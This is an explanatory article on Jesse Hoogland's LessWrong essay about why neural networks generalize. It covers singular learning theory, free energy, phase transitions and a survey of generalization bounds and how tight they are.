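# Jesse Hoogland's essay "Generalization, from thermodynamics to statistical physics"

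## The problem of generalization and Hoogland's turn to physics, up to mid-2023

"Generalization, from thermodynamics to statistical physics" is a long essay by Jesse Hoogland on why neural networks perform well on data they were not trained on. He posted it on the web forum LessWrong on 30 November 2023. Hoogland co-founded and directed Timaeus, an AI safety nonprofit. In 2026, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported, Timaeus merged with Resolution, a larger research organization with Hoogland on its founding team.

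A neural network is a function f(x, w) that turns an input x, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. The weights w are the numbers, often millions or billions of them, that training adjusts. A loss function ℓ scores each output against the correct answer y, and the training loss is the average score over the n examples in the training set:

Rₙ(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ)

The expected loss R(w) is the same average taken over everything the source of the data could produce. Researchers estimate it on a test set kept out of training. The generalization error is the gap between the expected loss and the training loss, |R(w) − Rₙ(w)|, so a network with an average loss of 0.1 on its training examples and 0.4 on new ones has a generalization error of 0.3. A small gap does not mean that a network performs well, since one that guesses at random does equally badly on both sets. The definition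 covers only new data from the same source, and Hoogland leaves other data aside.

A model class is the set of all functions that one architecture can compute as its weights vary. Ordinary training picks one member of it. Bayesian learning instead spreads probability over all the weights. It starts from a prior φ(w), which expresses how plausible each setting is before any data arrive, and updates it on the data Dₙ to give the posterior:

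p(w | Dₙ) = p(Dₙ | w) φ(w) / p(Dₙ)

The likelihood p(Dₙ | w) is the probability of the data under the network with weights w. The denominator p(Dₙ), the model evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and it measures how well the model class as a whole accounts for the data.

### The random-label experiment

The classical explanation for a small generalization error was that the model class is simple. If a class is too simple to fit noise, it can fit a large training set only when the data contain a real pattern, and that pattern will hold in new data too.

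Zhang and colleagues ran this test on neural networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. The paper first appeared in November 2016, though Hoogland's essay dates the result to 2018. They took CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, replaced all the labels with random ones, and trained ordinary image classifiers on it without changing the training settings. The networks fit the random labels perfectly, but their error on test images was 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. With true labels, the same architectures did well on both training and test images. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fit every training set perfectly, and test error rose towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

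In a 2026 retrospective, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, the LessWrong author LawrenceC notes that the networks took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long to fit random labels as true ones. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, a network reached 95.2% accuracy on randomly labelled training images, even though Zhang and colleagues had not tuned it for the task.

The essay's short version is that theorists had tried to show that networks cannot fit noise, and Zhang and colleagues showed that they can. A commenter who came back to the essay years later found this a little unfair to the theorists. People in 2016 already knew that networks could represent almost anything. Proofs that they have a very high VC dimension (the largest number of examples that a model class can label in every possible way) date from the late 1990s and early 2000s. People hoped that the training method might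 steer networks away from functions that fit noise, either through stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on small batches of examples, or through weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

LawrenceC, who entered the field as an undergraduate in early 2016, remembers the same cautious optimism and names some of the work behind it. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro had proposed a complexity measure based on the size of the weights. Hardt, Recht and Singer had proved that after a short run of SGD, removing one training example barely changes the loss on any test example. But any guarantee that depends only on the model class and the training method must give the same number for true labels as for random ones. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy is 90 percentage points, so the guaranteed bound must be at least that large,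 which makes it useless for true labels. Hardt and Recht also co-wrote the random-label paper. Weight decay did not help much either, since networks trained with it on ImageNet still memorized most of the random labels. A more recent philosophical treatment, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), interprets the experiment the same way. If training had confined networks to an effectively simple class, the random labels should have produced a high training error, and they did not.

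One reader of the retrospective objected that theorists already had a way around the problem. The standard 2014 textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David covers "nonuniform" learning, in which one divides a model class into many smaller classes and proves a separate guarantee for each. A network that ends up in a simple subclass then has a tight guarantee, however complex the rest of the class is. This objection seems right, and it means the problem would affect only guarantees that treat the whole class alike. It leaves open which division to use, and Hoogland went on to fill roughly that gap with singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models where different weights can compute the same function.

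LawrenceC calls the word "killed" in the title a bit of an exaggeration, and within days of posting had become slightly more positive about deep learning theory, mainly because of work that uses mean-field methods from physics. LawrenceC also credits SLT researchers with real insights, including the point that the older theory ignored directions in weight space along which the loss does not change. A commenter who works on mean-field theory replied that these insights are much older than SLT and mostly have nothing to do with singularities.

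### The physics that Hoogland borrows

A microstate of a gas is a complete description of it, down to the position and speed of every particle. A macrostate is a description in a few large-scale quantities such as volume and pressure, and an enormous number of microstates fit each one. The logarithm of that number is the macrostate's entropy, S. Each microstate s also has an energy E(s). A system that exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T settles into equilibrium, where each microstate occurs with probability

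p(s) = e^(−E(s)/T) / Z

in units that absorb Boltzmann's constant. Low-energy states are more likely, and the lower the temperature, the stronger the preference. The partition function Z is the sum of e^(−E(s)/T) over all microstates, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The free energy is F = −T log Z. One can also compute it for a single macrostate by summing over that macrostate's microstates alone, and if they all have energy E the result is F = E − TS. The system spends most of its time in the macrostate with the lowest free energy, which need not be the one with the lowest energy.

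Suppose macrostate A contains one microstate with energy 0, and macrostate B contains a thousand microstates with energy 5 each. The free energy of A is always 0, and that of B is 5 − T log 1000, or about 5 − 6.9T. At T = 1, B's free energy is −1.9, and the system is in B about 87% of the time because B's many microstates more than make up for its higher energy. At T = 0.5, B's free energy is +1.5, and the system is in A about 96% of the time. The two macrostates are equally likely near T = 0.72. In a system of very many particles, the energy differences and the entropies both grow with the number of particles, and the gradual shift between macrostates becomes a jump. Physicists call this a phase transition, an abrupt change in the large-scale state as a control such as temperature changes smoothly, as when water freezes. Mathematically, a derivative of the free energy becomes discontinuous.

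Thermodynamics can relate heat, pressure, temperature and other large-scale quantities to one another without reference to atoms. Statistical physics derives those relations from a system's microstates, and also gives finer information, such as how different parts of the system vary together. The essay's title refers to this difference between the two fields.

### The dictionary of January 2023

Hoogland had set out the link between learning and physics ten months before the essay, in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*. The post starts from Bayes' rule. Let Lₙ(w) be the average, over the training examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. This is the training loss in its probabilistic form, and the likelihood is e^(−nLₙ(w)), up to a factor that does not depend on w. Adding an exponent β, which works as an inverse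 temperature, turns the posterior into

p(w | Dₙ) = e^(−βnLₙ(w)) φ(w) / Z

Ordinary Bayesian updating is the case β = 1. The terms then line up as follows.

| Physics | Bayesian learning |
|---|---|
| Microstate | One setting of the weights |
| Energy | n times the training loss, plus a term for the prior |
| Equilibrium state | Posterior |
| Partition function Z | Model evidence |
| Free energy | Minus the logarithm of the evidence |
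| Phase transition | Change in which singularity dominates the posterior |

Most of this dictionary is just notation. Any Bayesian update has this form, including one for fitting a straight line, so the dictionary by itself cannot explain what is special about neural networks. That explanation has to come from the last row.

The network f(x) = abx, with two weights a and b, gives a simple example of a singularity. If the correct output is always 0, the loss is lowest wherever ab = 0, which is everywhere on the two axes of the (a, b) plane. The origin, where the axes cross, is a singularity because the set of best weights has no well-defined tangent there. More of the weights around it are nearly optimal than around other points on the axes. Larger networks also have many redundancies, where different weights give the same output. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections,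 doesn't change the output, and if a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. Hoogland is most interested in redundancies of the second kind, which can appear and disappear during training, because they let a network vary the number of parameters it effectively uses.

Watanabe proved that when data are plentiful, the most degenerate singularities in a region of weight space determine that region's free energy. As the data or model gradually changes, a different region, with a different singularity, can come to have the lowest free energy. SLT calls this a phase transition. A more complex singularity corresponds to a simpler function. Hoogland expects that with more data, the posterior will move to simpler singularities, and so to more complex functions that fit better.

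In January 2023, Hoogland gave "a tentative yes" to the question of whether any of this was useful in practice, because researchers had observed the predicted transitions in small toy models. The post then goes through a list of objections. One is that the theorems describe a limit of infinite data. Hoogland replies, "I guess it's my background in statistical physics", and adds that a few trillion tokens (the word fragments on which language models train) are much closer to infinity than to zero. Hoogland's joke leaves out that what counts as a lot of data depends on the size of the model, and models that train on trillions of tokens have billions of weights. Hoogland also makes the more serious point that physicists have successfully corrected such limits for systems of finite size.

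Two sources support Hoogland's physics background, at least in general terms. *Jesse Hoogland*, a profile from MATS, the training programme in which Hoogland wrote the post, mentions "a background in physics" without specifying the branch. Stephen Hsu's interview *AI DOOM* has a chapter called "From Physics to AI Safety".

Hoogland took other objections more seriously. The "generalization error" that SLT predicts differs from the quantity practitioners measure. The basic theory also assumes that some setting of the weights matches the true source of the data exactly, which never happens in real systems. The biggest doubt was whether theorems about the posterior should apply to training with SGD, which produces a single setting of the weights and does not carry out Bayesian inference.

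### An unfinished sequence

The November essay is the fourth and last post in a LessWrong sequence, *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, which began on 22 February 2023. According to the sequence's description, classical learning theory uses the wrong assumptions, limits, metrics and objectives, and a better theory will probably build on SLT.

The post just before the essay, *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, is about what networks can represent. Large enough networks can approximate any continuous function, but so can polynomials, and for an arbitrary function the number of parameters needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Better results require assumptions about the functions to be learned, for instance that they can be built in steps from smaller functions. Hoogland concludes more generally that classical theory fails because it tries to cover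 too much at once. A theory of generalization would instead break the model class into subclasses, much as thermodynamics divides microstates into macrostates. Hoogland calls this a "thermodynamics of learning" and promises that "the future of learning theory is physics."

In both this post and the essay, Hoogland announced a further post on optimization, or how close training gets to the best weights. It seems never to have appeared. The sequence page ends with the essay, and Hoogland's list of LessWrong posts, which runs to July 2025, has nothing on the subject. The missing post was the natural place to deal with SGD. Hoogland wrote in the essay that it would treat optimization as a process of selecting among different ways to generalize. Without it, the sequence ends before reaching the doubt that Hoogland had ranked highest in January.

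### Phase transitions as a research agenda

By the summer of 2023, Hoogland was working on a more practical use of the same ideas. On 12 July, Hoogland and co-authors posted "Towards Developmental Interpretability", which grew out of a first summit on SLT and AI alignment. In Daniel Filan's 2024 interview, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland credits the mathematician Daniel Murfet with proposing the wider programme of applying SLT to alignment.

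Interpretability researchers usually study the computations inside a network after training has finished. The July agenda proposes studying how the internal structure forms during training, as developmental biologists study an embryo to understand the adult animal. It focuses on phase transitions, which should be easy to spot because measurable quantities change sharply, and which may follow similar patterns in different networks. If a dangerous capability formed in a transition, developers who detected it could intervene or stop the training run.

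The authors' working hypothesis was that enough of what a network learns arises in phase transitions "to make phase transitions a valid organizing principle for interpretability", though they did not believe that all of it does. They made testing this hypothesis an immediate priority.

The agenda's argument has a gap, which its authors acknowledge. In SLT, phase transitions are jumps of the posterior as data accumulate, whereas interpretability researchers had reported sudden changes in a single network during training. In physics, the concept of a phase transition does not apply to a single particle. The authors conjectured that most of these sudden changes are still transitions in the SLT sense, because the shape of the loss landscape governs both kinds of change. At that point they had checked the details in only one toy model.

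A later reviewer on the Alignment Forum counted the agenda among the most interesting in the field but doubted that phase transitions should be central to it. The reviewer argued that SLT might explain generalization with or without them, and that this alone would be important enough. Another commenter thought the case for studying transitions was stronger than the authors had made it, because a network changes slowly enough between transitions for observers to see where it is heading, so the transitions are where a safety team could be caught by surprise.

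## The essay's survey of generalization bounds, November 2023

The November essay returns to the problem that the random-label experiment had left open. If a guarantee for neural networks cannot depend on the model class as a whole, it has to depend on something else, and Hoogland surveys the candidates. A generalization bound is a provable ceiling on how badly a trained network does on new data. Nearly all bounds, Hoogland observes, fit one form:

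R(w) ≤ B(Rₙ(w), Λₙ(w))

Here Λₙ is some measure of complexity, and B increases with both of its arguments. A network gets a good guarantee if it is simple and fits the training data well, but there is usually a trade-off between the two.

The bounds differ mainly in what Λₙ describes. Classical theory measures the complexity of a whole model class, which Hoogland calls the global approach. Later deep learning theory measures the complexity of a single trained network (local), and singular learning theory measures the complexity of a region of weight space (mesoscopic). This classification is a bit loose, since the essay treats compression bounds as both local and mesoscopic.

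### Bounds for a whole model class

Suppose that a model class F contains finitely many models and that losses lie between 0 and 1. For one model chosen before the data arrive, the training loss is an average of n independent numbers. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it misses the expected loss by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). But training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every model at once. The chance that at least one of them misleads is at most |F| times the chance for one. Requiring this to be no more than δ, and solving for n, gives

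n ≥ (1/2ε²)(log 2|F| + log 1/δ)

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves its finite-class bounds with the same two steps. A class that meets the condition is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in it has a generalization error below ε. The essay credits this framework to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant.

With ε = δ = 0.05, about 3,500 examples are enough for a class of 2^20 (about a million) models. A network with a million two-valued weights has 2^1,000,000 possible settings. The formula then requires about 139 million examples, far more than the 50,000 in the CIFAR10 training set.

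Real weights are not binary, and an infinite class makes log |F| useless. Much of classical theory consists of attempts to find a finite replacement. The VC dimension comes from counting labelings instead of models. A straight line can split three points in the plane, if they are not in a row, in all eight possible ways. It cannot do this with four. If the points are the corners of a square, for instance, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension of lines is therefore three. If a class has VC dimension d and contains a model that fits perfectly, it needs roughly

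n ≥ (c/ε)(d log 1/ε + log 1/δ)

examples, where c is a constant. A network that can fit random labels on its whole training set has a d of about n or more. The formula then requires more examples than there are, however many there are.

Rademacher complexity takes account of the actual inputs. One gives each training example a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1, finds the model whose outputs agree best with the signs, and averages the agreement over many draws:

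Rad = E[max over w of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ, w)]

The bound on the generalization error is twice this complexity plus a term that shrinks as n grows. For outputs of ±1, a class that fits every labeling has the maximum complexity of 1, and the bound is then larger than any gap that could occur, which theorists call vacuous. The random-label experiment comes close to measuring this complexity directly, and the result was near the maximum.

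Hoogland also discusses covering numbers, which count the balls of a given size needed to cover the model class. This approach divides the class into pieces but treats them all alike, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of weights.

A commenter asked why learning theorists prefer worst-case guarantees to guarantees that hold on average. Hoogland attributed this preference to the field's origins in computer science, where worst-case analysis is normal, and to some historical accident.

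### Bounds for a single network

Networks in the same class are not equally complex. For example, one can often set many of a trained network's weights to zero without hurting its performance. So a bound can use properties of the particular network that training produces, and most of these properties are forms of robustness to noise.

Margins describe robustness to noise in the inputs. The margin is the smallest distance from a training example to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. It is easy to compute for older methods such as support vector machines but intractable for deep networks. Hoogland also doubts that a wide margin means much once the boundary is complicated.

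Algorithmic stability describes robustness to changes in the training set. Let β be the most that the loss on any training example can change when one leaves that example out of training. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the generalization error is at most

2β + (4nβ + 1)√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

With n = 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a β of 1/n gives a bound of under 3 percentage points, while a β of 0.01 gives one of more than 1,000 points. The bound is useful only if each example's influence shrinks faster than 1/√n.

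Hoogland gives the most criticism to flatness, which describes robustness to noise in the weights. Small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss at a flat minimum but raise it a lot at a sharp one. In the 1990s Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that specifying a location in a flat region takes fewer bits, and that a network with a short description should generalize. Keskar and colleagues later found that SGD reaches flatter minima with small batches than with large ones, and that the networks trained with small batches do better on test data.

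Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, pointed out a flaw: one can often rescale a network's weights to make a minimum as sharp as one likes without changing the function. For example, the two-weight network f(x) = abx has squared loss (ab − 1)² on the single training example x = 1, y = 1. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function with zero loss. But the largest curvature at such a minimum is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 for the first and about 200 for the second.

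Kwon and colleagues responded with "adaptive" sharpness, which scales the disturbance of each weight to the weight's own size. This fixes the problem because raising both weights by 1% changes the product ab equally at either setting. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) then tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts generalization in larger networks. For 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Across the experiments, sharpness mostly correlated with training settings such as the learning rate. The essay cites this as the end of sharpness theory. However, the consistently negative correlations, where sharper networks did better, involved test data from a different source than the training data, a case the essay otherwise leaves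 aside.

Hoogland also makes a more basic objection, that the curvature measure approximates the loss around a minimum by a paraboloid, which one cannot do for neural networks because they are singular. This seems right for measures that use curvature alone. It is weaker against the measure that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested, the largest rise in loss within a set distance, because that measure does not require the loss to have a particular shape.

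The dispute continues, and *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) lists experiments on both sides, including the practical success of training methods that seek flat minima. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proposes another measure that rescaling does not change, but adaptive sharpness already had that property and still failed to predict test error. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) is more favorable to flat minima. It emphasizes local entropy, roughly the volume of low-loss weights in a neighborhood, and interprets the noise in SGD as a bias towards regions where this volume is large. This focus on regions is fairly close to Hoogland's own position.

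### From single networks to regions

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a probability distribution over weights. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, derive them from the finite-class bound. The term log |F| is the length of a model's name in a code that gives all models names of equal length. If a prior P makes some models more likely than others, a better code gives those models shorter names, and model h then costs only log 1/P(h). If a whole set of models does equally well, there is also no need to specify which one is meant. The cost falls to the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far the distribution Q after training has moved from the prior:

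average R ≤ average Rₙ + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)]

Both averages are over Q. The bound no longer depends on the size of the model class, and a Q spread over a broad region adds less to it than one concentrated on an exact setting. A related bound replaces the divergence with the mutual information between weights and data, which measures how much information the weights contain about the training set. This second bound holds only on average over possible training sets, and for real networks the mutual information is usually impossible to compute.

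Compression bounds put all of Q on one compressed network. If that network can be written down in L bits, then with probability 1 − δ its generalization error is at most √[(L log 2 + log 1/δ) / 2n]. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 24 percentage points for a network that fits into one kilobyte, and about 1,500 points for a million weights stored at 32 bits each. The bound is therefore useful only if the network can be compressed enough. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first useful guarantees for networks of practical size, but described them as "far from tight". Lotfi and colleagues went further by training only within a small random subspace of the weights and rounding the result to a few values. They also found that networks are harder to compress when the pixels or labels of the images are shuffled, so their measure, unlike the VC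 dimension, depends on whether the data contain a pattern.

Hoogland interpreted all three kinds of bound as early steps towards comparing regions, because each gives a single score to a set of weight settings, either those that Q covers or those that round to the same compressed network. Hoogland objected that theorists chose these sets for convenience. They often use Gaussian distributions, which do not match the posterior of a singular model, and pruning or rounding catches only some of a network's redundancies. Hoogland therefore expected that existing bounds "severely underestimate how compressible neural networks really are", and proposed SLT's learning coefficient as a more natural measure.

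### How tight the bounds are

The essay reproduces a table of results from Lotfi and colleagues and calls them "more or less state-of-the-art". Hoogland says the best bounds are ten times the error of the best models even on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that networks classify almost perfectly.

The table has two sets of figures, however. The tighter set uses data-dependent priors, which means training the prior on part of the data and evaluating the bound on the rest. Hoogland calls this a "dirty trick", though one that may point to something deeper, since it relates generalization to how a distribution changes with more data. Lotfi and colleagues are more critical, because they found that the prior alone, tested on the remaining data, does about as well as the full bound, so the bound explains little beyond the prior.

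Two papers give guarantees for ordinary trained networks without compressing them. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) train a second network that has a good guarantee, then add to that guarantee the rate at which the two networks disagree on unlabeled data. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrain the network five times, leaving out a fifth of the data each time. They then test how well a vote among nearest neighbors in the last hidden layer predicts the left-out labels, how often the vote matches the network, and how often the retrained and original networks agree.

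| Guaranteed maximum error | Splits off data | MNIST | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues | No | 11.6% | 58.2% | 94.6% | 93.5% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, data-dependent prior | Yes | 1.4% | 16.6% | 44.4% | 40.9% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Yes | 1.8% | 17.4% | – | – |
| Göring and colleagues, trained from scratch | Yes | 2.6% | 12.4% | 44.6% | – |
| Göring and colleagues, features from a pretrained model | Yes | – | 1.4% | 12.1% | 23.1% |

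For networks trained from scratch, the guaranteed error rates have changed little since 2022. The main advance is that the guarantees now cover the network people would actually use. The CIFAR10 network with the 12.4% guarantee has a test error of 4.3%. Using pretrained features gives a much tighter guarantee, within about two percentage points of the true error on ImageNet, but it takes the features as given.

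Tightness of this kind also explains little. Anyone with 10,000 labeled test images can apply Hoeffding's inequality to them, which gives a bound of about 5.5% for a network with a 4.3% test error. The results that split off data are more elaborate versions of that check. When Bazinet and colleagues used second networks whose guarantees came from PAC-Bayes or compression, their CIFAR10 bound rose to 28% or 35%. A bound that uses only the size of the weights came to 3.8 × 10²¹ percent. So for image classifiers, Hoogland's verdict mostly holds if it is limited to bounds that measure complexity.

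A month after the essay, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. The bounds required compressing the models so severely that they wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) avoided this severe compression by counting tokens instead of documents, which gives far more data points. Its bounds reach LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. However, token-level bounds cover a narrower kind of generalization, to a fresh draw of each next token after the same preceding text rather than to wholly new documents.

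Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, work through a typical case with 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per compressed parameter. The bound guarantees that the gap between training and test loss is at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the training loss is about 2. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11, so the bound is far from vacuous. But it allows the typical probability of the correct token to fall from about 14% to 2%, and the gaps researchers observe are far smaller.

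*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) compresses networks much further. A student model generates candidate training texts, a stronger teacher model selects among them, and the code records only the selections, from which one could rebuild the student. This takes around 1 bit per parameter, which would cut the gap in the worked example to roughly 0.7 nats. The bits per parameter fall as models grow, so the guarantee tightens. This supports Hoogland's suspicion that earlier methods had underestimated how compressible networks are.

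However, the guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) raises the same objection to earlier language-model bounds, which may not hold for the original, uncompressed models. Its proposed bound does cover the original models, but when Bazinet and colleagues computed it for CIFAR10, it came to 91% error, about the same as guessing.

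A bound can also be reasonably tight and still miss what makes networks generalize. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) changed training settings that barely affect test error and tracked how the complexity measures changed. Changing the learning rate alone reversed the trend of a popular measure of weight size. A standard PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it gave almost the same values for MNIST, pictures of clothing and CIFAR10, although the networks' errors on the three differ widely. Zhang and Louis argue that the 2022 compression bounds are fragile too.

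One bound did well in Zhang and Louis's tests, where it ranked the three datasets correctly and followed how error falls with more data. It depends on the probability that random weights give a function that fits the training set. That probability is a form of model evidence, and minus its logarithm is a free energy, the quantity Hoogland favors. The tests only partly support Hoogland's preference, because Zhang and Louis compute the bound with an approximation that leaves out how networks learn features, and the bound does not depend on the training method.

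## The free energy formula and how it explains generalization

The essay's own account of generalization rests on the free energy, minus the logarithm of the model evidence:

Fₙ = −log ∫ e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

As before, Lₙ(w) is the training loss in its probabilistic form and φ(w) is the prior. A model class has low free energy if the prior assigns enough probability to weights that fit the data well.

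Unlike the VC dimension, the free energy depends on the labels. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, points out that the evidence is a probability distribution over possible datasets, so it must sum to one. There are 10ⁿ ways to sort n images into ten classes. A typical random labeling therefore has an evidence of at most about 10^(−n), and a free energy of at least about 2.3n, however flexible the network is. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, that is about 115,000, the same as for random guessing. True labels can have a far lower free energy, so a theory based on it might explain why the same network generalizes when trained on true labels but not on random ones.

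The integral is intractable for networks of practical size, but Watanabe proved what it looks like when n is large:

Fₙ = nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded terms

Here w* is a setting of the weights that minimizes expected loss, λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Hoogland calls this the most important result of SLT.

### Deriving the formula from volumes

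Let K(w) be the amount by which a network's loss L(w) exceeds its minimum, L(w*). Apart from a constant factor, each setting of the weights contributes e^(−nK(w)) to the evidence. This contribution is at least about 37% of its maximum where K is below 1/n, but about 0.005% where K is 10/n. The evidence is therefore roughly e^(−nL(w*)) times V(1/n), where V(ε) is the prior probability that the loss is within ε of the minimum.

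Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, shows that for small ε this volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1). Setting ε = 1/n and taking the negative logarithm gives λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. This expression resembles an entropy because it counts how many settings of the weights are still good enough as the amount of data grows. This short argument ignores the random difference between training loss and expected loss. Accounting for that difference makes the full proof much harder.

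In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) put the same idea in terms of information. When an already small tolerance is halved, specifying the weights takes λ more bits. The table shows this calculation for four simple losses, with a uniform prior on each weight between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Share of the prior within 0.0001 of the minimum | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
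| w² | 1% | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 10% | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.008% | 1 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 5.6% | 1/2 | 2 |

The first and third losses are regular, so their λ is half the number of weights. The last is the loss of the two-weight network f(x) = abx when the correct output is always 0. Its near-optimal weights form a cross along the two axes, with an area of 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The logarithm appears because the cross thickens near the origin, and it is why m is 2. At this tolerance, the singular model has about 700 times as many acceptable weights as the regular model with two weights.

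Real losses are rarely simple powers. A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees a change of coordinates that makes the excess loss locally a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)u₂^(2k₂) and so on. The change also stretches volumes by a factor such as u₁^(h₁)u₂^(h₂). Each coordinate then has a ratio (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that share it. For w₁² + w₂², substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and stretches areas by |u|, so h = k = 1 and λ = 1, as in the table.

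The essay mistakenly describes λ as the largest of these thresholds among the best weights. It should be the smallest, because that one corresponds to the largest volume. The essay's formula for a single region also has a plus sign before (m − 1) log log n, which should be a minus sign there too.

### Heat capacity and prediction error

Differentiating the nL and λ log n terms twice with respect to n gives

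λ = −n² ∂²Fₙ/∂n²

In *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, LaMont and Wiggins (2017) recognized this expression as a heat capacity, which measures how much a system's energy rises with its temperature. They treat n as the inverse temperature, because more data confine the weights much as cooling confines a gas to its low-energy states. A regular model with d parameters has a heat capacity of d/2, which follows the same rule as the equipartition theorem in physics, where each degree of freedom adds 1/2.

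Real materials can fall below this value when some of their degrees of freedom freeze out, and LaMont and Wiggins found a parallel in singular models. They fitted a mixture of two exponential decays, whose three free parameters are the two decay rates and the proportion between them. In an ordinary case with 100 observations, the heat capacity was 1.5. When the true proportion of the second component was zero, so that its decay rate made no difference, the heat capacity fell to 0.61.

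The first derivative of the free energy gives a prediction about new data. The expected loss on the next example is exactly the expected rise in free energy from adding it, so for large n it is

L(w*) + λ/n

A regular model with 1,000 weights trained on 10,000 examples should end up 0.05 above the lowest possible loss, while a singular model of the same size with λ = 50 should be only 0.005 above it. These are predicted values, whereas the bounds in the essay's survey give only upper limits.

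However, Watanabe shows that the gap between test and training loss, which is the usual meaning of generalization error, averages 2ν/n rather than λ/n. Here ν is the singular fluctuation, which measures how much the networks in the posterior disagree about the training examples. In a regular model that can match the source of the data, ν and λ both equal d/2, but in singular models they can differ, and Hoogland concedes that little is known about ν in real systems. A small λ therefore means that predictions come close to the best the model class can make, but it is less informative about the gap that most of the surveyed bounds try to control.

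The prediction also applies to an ideal learner, which averages the predictions of all the networks in the posterior. For a single network drawn from the posterior, the expected excess is (λ + ν)/n. Watanabe's proof also requires that differences in loss between networks do not vary too much from one example to the next. He notes in his 2022 review that this condition can fail when a model is singular and cannot match the source of the data exactly, which is probably the usual situation for neural networks.

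### How the posterior selects a region

Statisticians have long chosen between model classes using the regular version of the formula, the Bayesian Information Criterion, which has d/2 in place of λ. In *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks Obey Occam's Razor*, part of an online introduction to SLT, Liam Carroll applies it to 61 noisy points from a parabola. A straight line scores 63.1, a parabola 62.8 and a cubic 64.8, so the parabola has the best (lowest) score. The cubic fits very slightly better, but the penalty for its extra parameter is larger than the improvement in fit.

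In a singular model, a similar selection happens within one model class. If we divide the weight space into regions, each region has a free energy F and a posterior probability proportional to e^(−F), so nearly all the probability goes to the region with the lowest free energy. Hoogland calls this internal model selection.

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 2, while region B has a loss of 0.08 and λ = 6. Using only the nL and λ log n terms, the free energies are:

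| n | Region A | Region B | Favored region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.2 | 35.6 | A |
| 1,457 | 160.3 | 160.3 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 1,018 | 855 | B |

The advantage of B's lower loss grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for its complexity grows only with log n, so B must eventually become more probable. This change is a phase transition in SLT's sense, and it is fairly abrupt. The odds are about 2,000 to 1 for A at n = 1,000 and about 15,000 to 1 for B at n = 2,000.

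In a regular model every region has λ = d/2, so only the loss distinguishes them. Hoogland's explanation is that neural networks can generalize because their regions have different values of λ. With limited data, the posterior stays in simple regions even though the model class contains complicated functions that fit better, and it moves to more complex regions only when there is enough data to justify them. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves an analogous result for reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards instead of correct answers.

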